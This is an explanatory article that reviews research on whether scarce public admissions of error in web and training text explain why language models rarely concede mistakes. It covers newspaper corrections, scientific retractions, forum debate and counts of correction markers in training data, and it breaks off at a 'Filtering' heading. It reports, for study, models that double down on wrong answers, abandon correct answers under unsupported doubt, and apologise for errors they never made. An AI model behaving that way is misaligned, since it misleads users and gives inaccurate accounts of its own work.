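# How scarce public admissions of error in web text shape language models' willingness to concede mistakes

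## What it means for a model to concede a mistake

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions and hold conversations. When a model makes a mistake, it may correct the error or defend it. It may also abandon a correct answer because a user doubted it. The scarcity hypothesis is the claim that models seldom concede mistakes honestly because people seldom admit their own in public writing, which leaves few examples in the training text.

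Suppose a user asks a model to name a politician born in New York City, and the model answers "Hillary Clinton". *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) gives this question and wrong answer; the rest of the exchange is made up for illustration. The user objects that Clinton was born in Chicago. The model might reply that she was born in New York and went on to represent the state in the Senate. This is doubling down, which means defending or repeating a wrong answer after someone has pointed out the error, or when the model could have noticed it. The true remark about the Senate makes the false claim more persuasive.

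A different reply might begin "I apologize if my previous response was unclear", a line that Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, recorded from ChatGPT in 2023. If the reply stops there, it doesn't identify an error, and the user still has no politician who fits. An honest correction would say that the first answer was wrong because Clinton was born in Chicago, and that Theodore Roosevelt fits.

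If a model apologizes for a mistake without correcting it, the error stands, however well the apology is worded. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) built chatbot replies from an apology and a repair, then varied the apology while holding the repair constant. Their 162 participants generally preferred apologies that explained how the error came about. But even the most perfunctory apology in the experiment came with a correction.

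From here on, a concession is a model's statement that something it said earlier was wrong, *whether or not it was*. This definition doesn't depend on whether chatbots can really apologize. Magnus and colleagues argue that they can't, because they lack the linguistic and moral agency that apology requires. The definition does cover cases where the supposed mistake can't be checked. In one conversation that Magnus and colleagues describe, a user opened by claiming that an earlier answer had cost them $130. Microsoft's Copilot apologized and offered to give the correct information "this time", though the conversation contained no earlier answer.

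A model can also capitulate, giving up a right answer because someone objects, without a good reason to change. In an example from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a model correctly identifies Brendan Canty as a musician. The user doubts this and asks whether the model is sure, without offering any evidence, and the model replies that Canty is a poet. Ma and colleagues compare this with a case in which the user supplies a reference note on Max Bruch's first violin concerto and the model replaces its wrong answer, Tchaikovsky, with Bruch. A reader who did not know the facts would see a model changing its mind in both conversations.

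### Four outcomes

An answer is right or wrong, and the model either holds to it or concedes. That gives four outcomes.

| First answer | Model holds | Model concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Justified persistence | Capitulation, if it follows an objection; otherwise a mistaken retraction |
| Wrong | Doubling down, if the error was pointed out or noticeable | Honest concession, with or without a repair |

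*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same grid for models that review their own answers without outside feedback. The paper reduces the grid to two rates: how often a model keeps its right answers and how often it corrects its wrong ones.

Sorting real replies into the grid is hard because a model's wording may not match its final answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions and recorded the opening of each reply separately from the final choice. One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a phrase such as "You're right" but abandoned only about a fifth of its right answers. Its apologetic openings are therefore a very poor measure of how often it changed its answer.

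The usual vocabulary does not help much either. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. SycEval, a test that rebuts a model's first answer, counts any resulting change in correctness as sycophantic. It calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a rival test, objects that a model raises its overall sycophancy score by correcting itself after a valid challenge. The objection seems right, but SycEval also reports the two directions separately, and those figures are more useful than the overall score.

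A high concession rate alone doesn't show that a model recognizes its mistakes. A model that concedes after nine objections in ten may be scrupulous about its errors, or it may agree with everybody. The rate is also easy to change without improving the model's answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* compared two prompts for Llama3-8B-Instruct, one that merely repeated the question and one that urged the model to look for errors. With the second prompt, the share of wrong answers it corrected rose from 29% to 49%, averaged over three tests, but the share of right answers it kept fell from 91% to 68%. Because most of its first answers had been right, it lost more right answers than it gained.

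Training can also make a model concede when it shouldn't. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to accept persuasion, and the rate at which it adopted misinformation rose from about 61% to 86%. A low concession rate isn't evidence of good judgment either. Ma and colleagues trained a smaller Llama model to stand firm under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, its capitulation rate fell by 33 points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers when shown good evidence fell by about 50 points.

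### Recall and precision

What is needed is a pair of measures that reward a model for conceding the right things. Yang and Jia supply one. They study model retraction: a model's unprompted acknowledgement that its answer is wrong, even if it offers no better one. (Retracting a scientific paper is another matter.) Their two measures are

- retraction recall = wrong answers retracted ÷ all wrong answers
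- retraction precision = wrong answers retracted ÷ all answers retracted

A model has low recall if it doesn't admit its errors and low precision if it retracts true statements. The same ratios can measure concessions made after an objection, provided the test includes right answers as well as wrong ones.

Take 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, and three imaginary models.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Recall | Precision |
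|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always concedes | 30 | 70 | 100% | 30% |
| Never concedes | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |
| Discriminates | 21 | 7 | 70% | 75% |

The model that always concedes has perfect recall, but its concessions don help users tell which answers are wrong. An answer has a 30% chance of being wrong both before and after the model concedes. The discriminating model concedes in only 28 cases out of 100, and 75% of the answers it takes back are wrong, compared with 12.5% of the answers it stands by (9 of 72).

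High precision alone is just as easy to achieve. A model that retracted one wrong answer and nothing else would have 100% precision but only about 3% recall. Precision also depends on how many errors a test contains. If 60 of the 100 answers were wrong instead of 30, the precision of a model that always concedes would double from 30% to 60% with no change in its behavior.

Accuracy after the concession depends on the new answer the model gives. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons for wrong ones, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, then accuracy afterwards is *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. The change in accuracy is (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*. Lee points out that objections therefore improve accuracy only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

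Suppose the discriminating model replaces every wrong answer it retracts with the right one, and every right answer it retracts with a wrong one. Then *c* is 0.7, *k* is 0.1, and accuracy rises from 70% to 84%. At these rates, retractions improve accuracy only when fewer than 87.5% of first answers are right. On an easier task, where 95% were right, the model would lose 6 points because it would have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. The model that always concedes would fall from 70% to 30% on the original task, even if it corrected every error.

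A model can be made to concede almost indiscriminately. The models that Yang and Jia tested retracted at most about a quarter of their wrong answers, mostly with high precision. Yang and Jia then altered the internal activations of one model, Llama3.1-8B, to push it towards treating its own answer as false. When the model had to continue its sentence after the answer, the share of wrong answers it retracted on one dataset rose from 57% to 97%, but precision fell from 83% to 50%, meaning that half of the answers it retracted were correct.

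Self-correction requires more than retraction, because the model has to notice its error and repair it. Researchers also use this term loosely. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found "self-correction" applied to everything from a model revising its answer unaided to one revising after feedback from a code interpreter or search engine. Even unaided revision often begins with an instruction to check the answer. Self-correction counts as unprompted only when nobody has objected to the answer or asked the model to check it.

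### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage gives it a different kind of lesson about mistakes.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in mostly web text, and training adjusts it to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for the fully open Olmo 3 models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

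Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter run on selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens and deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. So a model may learn from curated examples of reasoning before developers begin to turn it into an assistant. Frontier models also train on more than web text. Anthropic lists public internet text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models among the training material for its 2026 model Claude Fable 5.1.

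Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen example answers. Developers can include error-correction traces, which are examples that contain a mistake followed by its correction. In preference training, human or AI raters compare answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like agreement more than accuracy, the model can learn to agree.

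In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. In mathematics, the scorer may check only the final result. The model can then learn to correct itself without human examples, because if revisiting a faulty step leads to more correct results, training makes revisiting more likely.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training, the stage to which researchers have commonly traced it. The finished models alone could not have shown this, so the study tested successive checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in training. On all three of its benchmarks, the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy score that the model had after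 preference training.

### Three claims in one hypothesis

The scarcity hypothesis is really three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To test the claim that people rarely admit mistakes in writing, researchers need to measure the share of known errors that writers acknowledged. A raw count of admissions could be low because the writers made few mistakes.

The claim that admissions are rare in training text needs separate evidence from the claim about people, because developers filter web text, remove duplicates and add synthetic material, any of which could change the proportion. That evidence has to come from counts in actual training corpora, based on a careful definition of an admission. Magnus and colleagues attribute chatbot apologies to models echoing the kinds of things that humans say. If they are right, apologetic phrases are unlikely to be scarce, and the shortage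 must concern something narrower, such as writers who identify a particular error of their own and repair it. Admissions could also be a tiny proportion of a corpus and still be numerous, since one token in 100,000 amounts to 59 million tokens in a corpus of 5.9 trillion.

The causal claim is that the rarity of public admissions changes how models behave. It could be false even if admissions are rare everywhere, because post-training might teach models to concede, or models might fail to concede for an unrelated reason. The hypothesis most naturally predicts low recall, meaning that models concede few of their actual mistakes. It explains capitulation less easily, since a model that had learned only that people never back down should also stand by its right answers. A defender could reasonably reply that the missing examples are the ones that show *when* to back down. But that is a different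 hypothesis from a simple shortage of concessions, and it also makes a prediction about precision, the share of concessions that are warranted.

Only an experiment that changes the training data can test the causal claim directly, and what it can show depends on the stage of training at which the data changes. If adding corrections during fine-tuning improves a model, that shows models can learn from corrections, but not that the scarcity of corrections in web text caused the original fault. To test that, researchers could pretrain two models on text that differs only in how often writers admit their errors, give both the same post-training, and compare their recall and precision in conceding mistakes.

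## How often people correct themselves in public

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, measured how often newspapers correct their mistakes. He found out how many mistakes there were by asking people named in the stories.

### Newspapers

According to the online magazine Slate, the researchers collected 3,600 locally written stories from ten US dailies, including the Miami Herald and the San Jose Mercury News, leaving out sports, opinion pieces and reviews. For each story, they asked one main source with firsthand knowledge of the events about factual errors. About 69% replied, reporting 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of the stories for which a survey came back.

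The newspapers corrected 23 of those 1,220 stories, or 1.9%. None of the ten papers corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Many of these errors went uncorrected because newspapers didn't know about them, not because they refused to admit them. Only about one source in ten told the newspaper about the mistake. The 130 stories whose sources said they had complained are a fairer test of willingness. Maier's account in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* counts four corrections among them, or 3%, which is too few to show whether complaining helped. Yet surveys that Maier cites found that most American newspaper editors and reporters believe a correction "always" follows a detected error.

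The study relied on the sources to identify errors, and most of the errors were small, such as a wrong age or job title, so an editor might reasonably have left some uncorrected. The figures are also about twenty years old and cover printed newspapers. But they still give a good idea of what a reader would have seen. Someone who read all of the roughly 2,500 stories in the survey would have found a correction for fewer than one in a hundred, and no sign that another 1,197 were wrong.

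### Science

Researchers often know things about their own studies that no outsider could find out, such as which analyses they ran but didn't report. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) investigated how often researchers act on that knowledge.

The Loss-of-Confidence Project began by inviting psychologists to publish statements about findings of their own that they no longer believed. Authors had to have lost confidence in the main result because of a flaw in the study or its analysis, and had to take responsibility for the flaw. The project's website drew about 4,700 page views, and 13 statements were submitted. Julia Strand explained in hers that a timing error in her software had produced the effect she had published. Tal Yarkoni described most of his conclusions from a 2005 study of brain activity as absurd.

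The team also ran an anonymous survey, which gives a better idea of how many people had kept quiet. They circulated it on social media and scientists' mailing lists, and 316 people completed it. Of these, 139 (44%) had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 45 weren't sure. Each of the 139 then answered questions about the case for which they felt most responsible.

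Only 24 of the 139 (17%) said that their loss of confidence was on the public record. Twenty-one had disclosed it informally, such as in a remark in a later paper, a blog post or a conference talk. Three had retracted or formally corrected the original article.

The 17% is a share of researchers with doubts about their work, not of all researchers. It isn't a share of known errors either, because a person can lose confidence in a finding without being sure it is wrong. Rohrer and colleagues also caution that their respondents don't represent scientists in general. Some came from groups that discuss research methods, whose members may be unusually ready to criticize their own work.

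Retraction counts cover far more papers, but they are a poor measure of honesty. A retraction is a notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) counted 46,087 retractions at ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026, with rates from about 4 per 10,000 papers at Elsevier to 320 per 10,000 at Hindawi. For the literature as a whole, *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 per 10,000, and an annual rate that passed 20 per 10,000 in 2022.

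Even 20 retractions per 10,000 papers is only 0.2%, whereas the survey respondents had, by a rough estimate, lost confidence in more than 10% of their publications. That gap is very wide, though many of those papers may not deserve a retraction.

A retraction rate also has the wrong denominator for this purpose, since it divides by all papers rather than by flawed ones. The numerator is a poor measure too, because it includes retractions that authors probably didn't initiate. RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, the annual report of an open database, records 6,844 retraction notices in 2025. Over the life of the database, the leading reasons are fake peer review, manipulated data or images, and plagiarism, while methodological flaws account for 1.9% of its publications. A retraction for fake peer review is more likely to follow from a publisher's investigation than from an author's decision to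 admit wrongdoing. One journal, Heliyon, issued 612 notices in 2025, up from 24 the year before, and it is unlikely that hundreds of its authors independently decided to come forward. RetractBASE doesn't report how many retractions authors requested.

### Online argument

On most internet forums, a person who has lost an argument can stop replying. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a user posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster is expected to answer it with a "delta" (Δ) and explain what changed.

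*The language of opinion change on social media* (Monti, Aiello and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,690,687 comments from the forum's social and political discussions, of which 38,165, or about 1%, won a delta. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (Na and DeDeo, 2022) found roughly the same rate among 5.8 million replies.

In 44% of the discussions that Monti and colleagues studied (20,239 of 46,046), at least one comment had a delta. The 1% figure is lower because it counts each comment separately, so it doesn't measure the share of people who changed their minds. Discussions averaged about 80 comments, and one could persuade the poster even if the other 79 failed.

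Participants other than the original poster can also award deltas, which complicates the count. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) considered only deltas from the original poster, in discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster. The poster changed their view in about 30% of those discussions.

The rate per person would also be different, because one person can start several discussions. In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) counted 20,436 posts by 13,704 posters over the forum's first two and a half years, or about 1.5 each. If 30% of those posts had ended in a delta from the poster, at most 45% of posters would have given one. The share would be smaller if some posters gave deltas on more than one post.

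The rate per discussion is the more useful measure of how willing people are to concede. The rate per comment, at which one comment in a hundred wins somebody over, is closer to how often concessions would appear in a language model's training text. Long arguments succeed even less often. Tan and colleagues found that when a challenger had written five replies in a back-and-forth with the poster, about one attempt in 3,000 won a delta. None of the 129 attempts with six or more replies did.

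This forum is for people who want to have their minds changed. Its rules require posters to accept that they may be wrong, or at least to want help changing their view. Posters must also explain their reasons at some length and reply to challengers promptly, and moderators enforce these rules. Tan and colleagues warn that people may behave differently in less open-minded places. A delta also marks a changed opinion, often about politics or morals, rather than an admission of a factual mistake. So neither the 30% nor the 44% is a guide to the rate on the web at large, which is probably much lower.

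### Speech and edited text

In conversation, people correct themselves in the middle of a sentence. One speaker in Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, said that some people were "just standing" around, then changed it to "sitting". For *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) selected 576 utterances with single-word repairs like this one and 480 without repairs from the recordings. They chose them for an experiment, so the proportion doesn't show how often people make repairs in ordinary talk.

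In the experiment, volunteers read each utterance as the speaker first said it, before any repair, and replaced a word if one seemed wrong. When the speaker had made a repair, the readers still left the sentence unchanged 55% of the time. Speakers evidently fixed many slips that others might never have noticed. The newspapers in Maier's study, by contrast, corrected four stories out of 130 after someone had complained.

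Part of the difference is that a writer can correct a slip by deleting it. A novelist who types "standing" and then replaces it with "sitting" has corrected herself just as the speaker did, but her readers see only the second word. Writers may therefore correct themselves as often as speakers do without leaving any sign of it in the finished text. This matters for the scarcity hypothesis because visible corrections could be rare in the text models are trained on even if people were willing to admit their mistakes.

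People who prepare text for research can remove still more. Before training software to predict who would win an argument, Tan and colleagues removed the explicit edits that users had added to their posts and comments. To predict which posters would change their minds, they also dropped every post containing the word "changed", because notes about a change of mind gave away the answer. These steps removed some of the passages in which people said they had changed their minds.

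### Why people keep quiet

Rohrer and colleagues asked the researchers who had not gone public with their doubts why they hadn't. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough of the doubt | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt coauthors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable venue | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
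| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation ranks last among the reasons respondents gave, although people may be reluctant to admit it even in an anonymous survey. Rohrer and colleagues consider it more important than their respondents did. They also point out that a scientist who spends a month correcting an old paper loses a month of new work, and that colleagues are less likely to see the correction as a real contribution.

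Scientists have no standard procedure for announcing that they no longer believe a result, and some who tried to correct or retract their own papers found journals slow and reluctant to help. Retraction also carries a stigma because so many retractions follow misconduct. An author who made an honest mistake may not want to be listed with people who invented their data.

Journalists also have reasons not to admit errors. The American Press Institute warns that reporters who fear discipline for admitting errors may try to hide them, though it offers this as advice to newsrooms and does not measure how often it happens. The Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them years old, and wrote that reporters and editors could neglect such requests with little consequence.

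These habits can change quickly when an organization changes its rules. After National Public Radio adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years, according to Nieman Reports. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate plausibly attributes the increase to the paper making it easier for readers to report errors, rather than to greater carelessness. If so, a low rate of public correction partly reflects how institutions handle complaints, not just human nature.

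Online, an author or publisher can avoid the embarrassment of admitting a mistake by deleting it. Some news organizations "scrub" their errors, removing whole stories without explanation. Academic publishers sometimes remove papers too. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes computing research, keeps removed works in a private archive, and Oppenlaender objects that outside scholars can't check what is in it. Deletion stops an error from spreading from its original page, but it leaves no example of anyone admitting the error.

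It isn't clear how much people lose by admitting a mistake. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that the fear of doing so is exaggerated, because psychologists who publicly disowned their own findings had received positive reactions. One of them was Dana Carney, who announced in 2016 that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to publish. But people who expect a hostile reception are less likely to come forward, so the known cases may be unusually positive. In journalism, the Washington Post says in its policy that confessing error improves its credibility, while Gillmor (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, accepts that corrections may damage a newsroom's credibility in the short term but argues that journalists should take that risk. Testing whether people overestimate the harm would require comparing what they expect to lose by admitting an error with how others then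 judge them, which the loss-of-confidence survey did not do.

### Changing a view without changing the record

Even after someone publicly admits a mistake, others can still find and repeat the original claim. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. A reanalysis overturned the result, and in 2014 they co-wrote a commentary saying so. Four years later, as Rohrer and colleagues recount, a German national weekly cited the original finding as if it were still valid. The journalist published a correction within a month of learning that it had been overturned.

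Liu (2026), in *Changing a View Is Not Amending a Record*, built a simulation around this distinction. Its agents follow equations with values that Liu chose, and no human participants took part. Each simulated world has 36 agents, who first see partial evidence about an accusation, and many publicly condemn the accused. All of them then receive fuller evidence, which leads some to change their private view. In each of the next 24 rounds, an agent says something new about the case and has a 50% chance of revisiting its old statement.

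The agents also tend to go along with their neighbors. In one version of the simulation, they respond to what their neighbors are saying now, and in the other, to their neighbors' old statements as they currently stand. Among agents who had privately changed their minds, 30% never amended their accusation in the first version and 49% in the second. An old accusation that hasn't been withdrawn looks like continuing support, which discourages other agents from withdrawing theirs. When every agent revisited its old statement in every round, the figure was 27% in both versions.

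Those percentages aren't estimates of how people behave. With other settings, for example if agents attend less to old statements, the difference can vanish or reverse. In the model, an error can outlast its author's belief in it even without social pressure. If an author withdraws an old statement with probability *r* in each round, the chance that it still stands after *k* rounds is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. Suppose someone rereads an old post in one round out of twenty, and would then withdraw it four times out of five. Then *r* is 0.04, and the post has a 38% chance of still standing after 24 rounds.

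The loss-of-confidence survey found the same separation among real people. In it, 139 researchers had changed their view of a finding, 24 had said so in public, and three had changed the record of the original paper. Most of the 24 had made their admission outside the paper it concerned. A language model trained on both the paper and the admission could learn the mistake from one and the correction from the other, without ever seeing a writer make a claim and then take it back in the same passage.

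## How often corrections appear in training data

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people admit mistakes in a web corpus used to train language models. This is the main gap in the evidence for the scarcity hypothesis. The newspapers Maier studied and the arguments on r/ChangeMyView give some idea of what people publish, but not of how much of it ends up in a training corpus.

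Tools for such a count exist. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *What's In My Big Data?*, a platform for counting and searching text in very large corpora, and an index called infini-gram can look up an exact phrase among trillions of tokens. Looking up "I stand corrected" would be easy, but interpreting the result would be much harder, as the nearest existing counts show.

### Web text

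Apologetic words are common online. Lutzky and Kehoe (2017), in *I apologise for my poor blogging*, searched 181 million words of blog posts and reader comments for "sorry", "regret", "forgive" and five other words that people use to apologize. Together, the eight words appeared about 59 times per 100,000 words. (The article prints "per 1000", but the totals it cites fit only 100,000.) More than half of these uses were "sorry". If other web text is similar, apologetic words also appear often in models' training data.

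Many of those words are not admissions of error, however. For example, "afraid" can describe a fear of spiders, and "sorry" can describe the state of a house. In a companion study, *Oops, I didn't mean to be so flippant*, the same researchers listed the words that most strongly distinguish "sorry" from the other apology words in these blogs. The top one was "hear", presumably because bloggers were sorry to hear somebody's bad news.

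"Oops" comes closer to an admission of error. The companion study found 4,689 uses of "oops" and variants such as "ooops" and "whoops", about one in every 39,000 words. They often occurred near "forgot" and "meant", as in one blogger's "Oops, forgot the time difference". Only 7% had "sorry" within four words, so a search for standard apologies would have missed most of them.

Even at a hundredth of that rate, a corpus of a trillion words would contain about 260,000 uses of "oops", so small public corrections don't seem to be scarce in absolute terms. But forgetting a time difference is easy to admit, and a model could learn to write "oops" about a typo without learning to withdraw a claim it has just defended.

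Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting corrections in pretraining text. For *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, they randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text, and used a language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to look for four reasoning habits in each document. These included backtracking, in which a writer drops an approach after finding that it fails ("This approach won't work because..."), and verification, in which the writer checks a result. The paper charts the average count per document, but its text gives no figures and reports only that backtracking and verification "appear infrequently".

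This is some evidence of scarcity, but it concerns a different kind of text from public admissions of error. Someone who abandons a substitution halfway through a problem hasn't told anyone anything false. Mathematical text is also an odd place to look for second thoughts, since authors usually publish only the approach that worked. The paper doesn't describe any check of Qwen's readings against human ones. Gandhi and colleagues later trained a model on text with more of these habits, but the count alone doesn't show how their rarity affects a model.

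Ordinary web text seems to contain enough examples of self-correction for a model to learn some of it. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested OLMo-2 models partway through pretraining and found small but growing amounts of explicit self-reflection, sometimes followed by a correction. The researchers were surprised to see this much from "organic web datasets" and left open which documents were responsible.

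### Post-training data

Better figures exist for post-training datasets, which are much smaller. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted how often eight of them contain the correction markers "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".

| Dataset | Median markers per example | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenHermes2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
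| Infinity-Instruct-7M | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tulu3-sft-olmo-2-mixture | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 | 273 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 170 | 278 | 326 |

The first five are ordinary datasets of instructions and answers. At least half of their examples contain no marker, and about 95% contain at most one. Mixture-of-Thoughts and OpenThoughts3 consist of long thinking traces generated by reasoning models.

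The zeros are more informative than the high numbers. "But" and "However" appear in plenty of writing that corrects nothing, so the list should overcount corrections, yet it matches almost nothing in the ordinary datasets. It could miss a correction such as "Sorry, I meant 1987", but these datasets probably contain few examples of anyone changing course mid-answer.

The high numbers partly reflect length, because Tsui counted markers per example and reasoning traces are long. If a trace with 170 markers runs to 10,000 words, a 200-word answer with the same rate of markers would contain three or four. Most ordinary answers contain none, so on these assumptions length would explain only part of the difference. Comparing markers per thousand words would be fairer.

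Although s1K-1.1 is a reasoning dataset, its median example contains no correction markers, so the difference between ordinary and reasoning data isn't consistent. The count may have covered only the short final solutions and left out the reasoning that led to them. If it did cover the reasoning, then at least half of the examples in this reasoning dataset have no marker. Either way, the label "reasoning" isn't enough to assume that a dataset contains many corrections.

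Tsui suggests that corrections are missing because the people who write and rate example answers prefer polished, error-free ones, and that synthetic datasets inherit this preference. This is plausible but can't be tested with the table. If Tsui is right, this shortage has little to do with people's reluctance to admit mistakes in public, since people writing example answers leave out false starts because their job is to supply a good answer.

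Developers can also make a phrase common in post-training data even when it hardly appears on the web. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) measured how often the stock phrases that chatbots use about themselves appear in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma v1.7, and in two post-training mixtures used for the OLMo 2 models. These are some of the rates per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Fine-tuning mixture | Preference mixture |
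|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 742 times in the 2.6 trillion tokens of Dolma and 1,737 times in a fine-tuning mixture about 1/4,000 the size. The sizes of the post-training mixtures are approximate because Šekrst estimated them from character counts, and Dolma v1.7 stands in for the slightly different corpus used to train OLMo 2. The preference mixture also includes answers that raters rejected, so a high rate there doesn't show that they liked the phrase. These limitations could not account for a difference in rate of four orders of magnitude.

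Šekrst didn't count admissions or apologies, but "I was wrong" could likewise be rare on the web and common in post-training data, or the reverse. A count from web text alone would therefore be a poor guide to how many admissions a finished model was trained on, and a worse one to how many of those were in an assistant's voice.

### What marker counts measure

A marker may introduce a real correction, a check that finds nothing wrong, or neither. Researchers have mostly studied this in the output of reasoning models. Their work is relevant to training data because datasets like OpenThoughts3 consist of such output.

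In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models and examined what each model wrote after first reaching an answer. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

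The 98% figure is a share of all reflections, including those after a correct first answer, when the model had nothing to fix. It therefore doesn't measure how often the model fixed the errors it did make. Kang and colleagues also left out anything the model corrected before its first answer. For these reasons, the figure doesn't establish that 98% of markers are empty, though a trace with 170 markers could still easily contain 170 hesitations and no change of answer.

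The detector in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) searched models' mathematical reasoning for "wait", "mistake", "incorrect", "recalculate" and similar words. The researchers checked 100 matches by hand and found that 94% were genuine cases of self-correction or recalculation. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite, because a model that redoes a sum and gets the same number has genuinely recalculated but, in their terms, has only confirmed its answer. Whether a count of these words is valid therefore depends on whether it is meant to measure recalculation or correction. For the scarcity hypothesis, a recalculation that finds no error doesn't qualify.

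A longer list of phrases doesn't solve the problem. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a list that ranges from "I was wrong" and "scratch that" to "instead of" and "rather than". The researchers call the result a surface measure. They had not yet checked it against hand labels, so they used it only to compare conditions.

A model can explicitly admit errors more often without talking more about checking its work. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), two versions of a model wrote phrases such as "let me verify" about equally often on a set of competition problems, but one wrote "I was wrong" 88 times and the other 60. Counting both kinds of phrase together would have hidden some of that difference.

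Corrections are even harder to identify by keyword in web text. "Wait" usually signals a second thought when a model is doing algebra, but on a web page it may refer to waiting for a bus. "Error" is often part of a software message. We therefore can't assume that the 94% precision found in mathematical reasoning holds for Common Crawl without measuring it there.

Quotation also makes corrections harder to count, since a news report may print a politician's apology and a novel may contain a confession. Šekrst had this problem when using search patterns to sort models' replies. In one condition, Šekrst gave the models a sentence such as "I am conscious" and asked what had generated it. The patterns classed 72 of the final model's replies as claims to consciousness, but all 72 turned out to be quoting the sentence in order to discuss it. Irony is at least as difficult, because "I stand corrected"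 can be a sincere concession or a sneer.

### Errors that travel without their corrections

A correction may appear far from the error it corrects. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched public training datasets for errors that an institution had already corrected. For example, the French version of one EU directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, until an official correction changed this to two.

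In EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law, Gracia could test 2,082 corrections to the law. The uncorrected wording was still there in 1,989 cases, or 95.5%. A search of three of the dataset's files, which contain 337,204 documents, found no official correction notices. peS2o, the scientific part of Dolma, holds about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145, Gracia found that 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus.

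Corrections were almost as rare on the general web. In a sample of FineWeb, a large corpus of web pages, Gracia found websites still copying 60 verified mistakes in Internet standards after someone had reported them. Only two of the 60 also appeared in corrected form on a page collected after the report.

Readers have reason to be cautious about these figures because Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring instrument, a single AI model did almost all of the reading, and several of the study's own checks failed at the first attempt. The 95.5% depends on a search rule that Gracia revised after one of those failures. But the revised rule passed its next check, and the gap is so large that moderate errors in the search wouldn't close it.

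The gap's effect on models is less clear. Gracia compared a model trained on legal text with the general model it was built from. The legal model preferred the uncorrected wording in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, although Gracia had expected the legal model to prefer it more often.

These are also institutional corrections, and in most of them no author says "I got this wrong". They do show that training data often contains an error without its correction. The researchers who disowned their findings outside the original papers also left the error and its correction in separate documents.

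### Filtering

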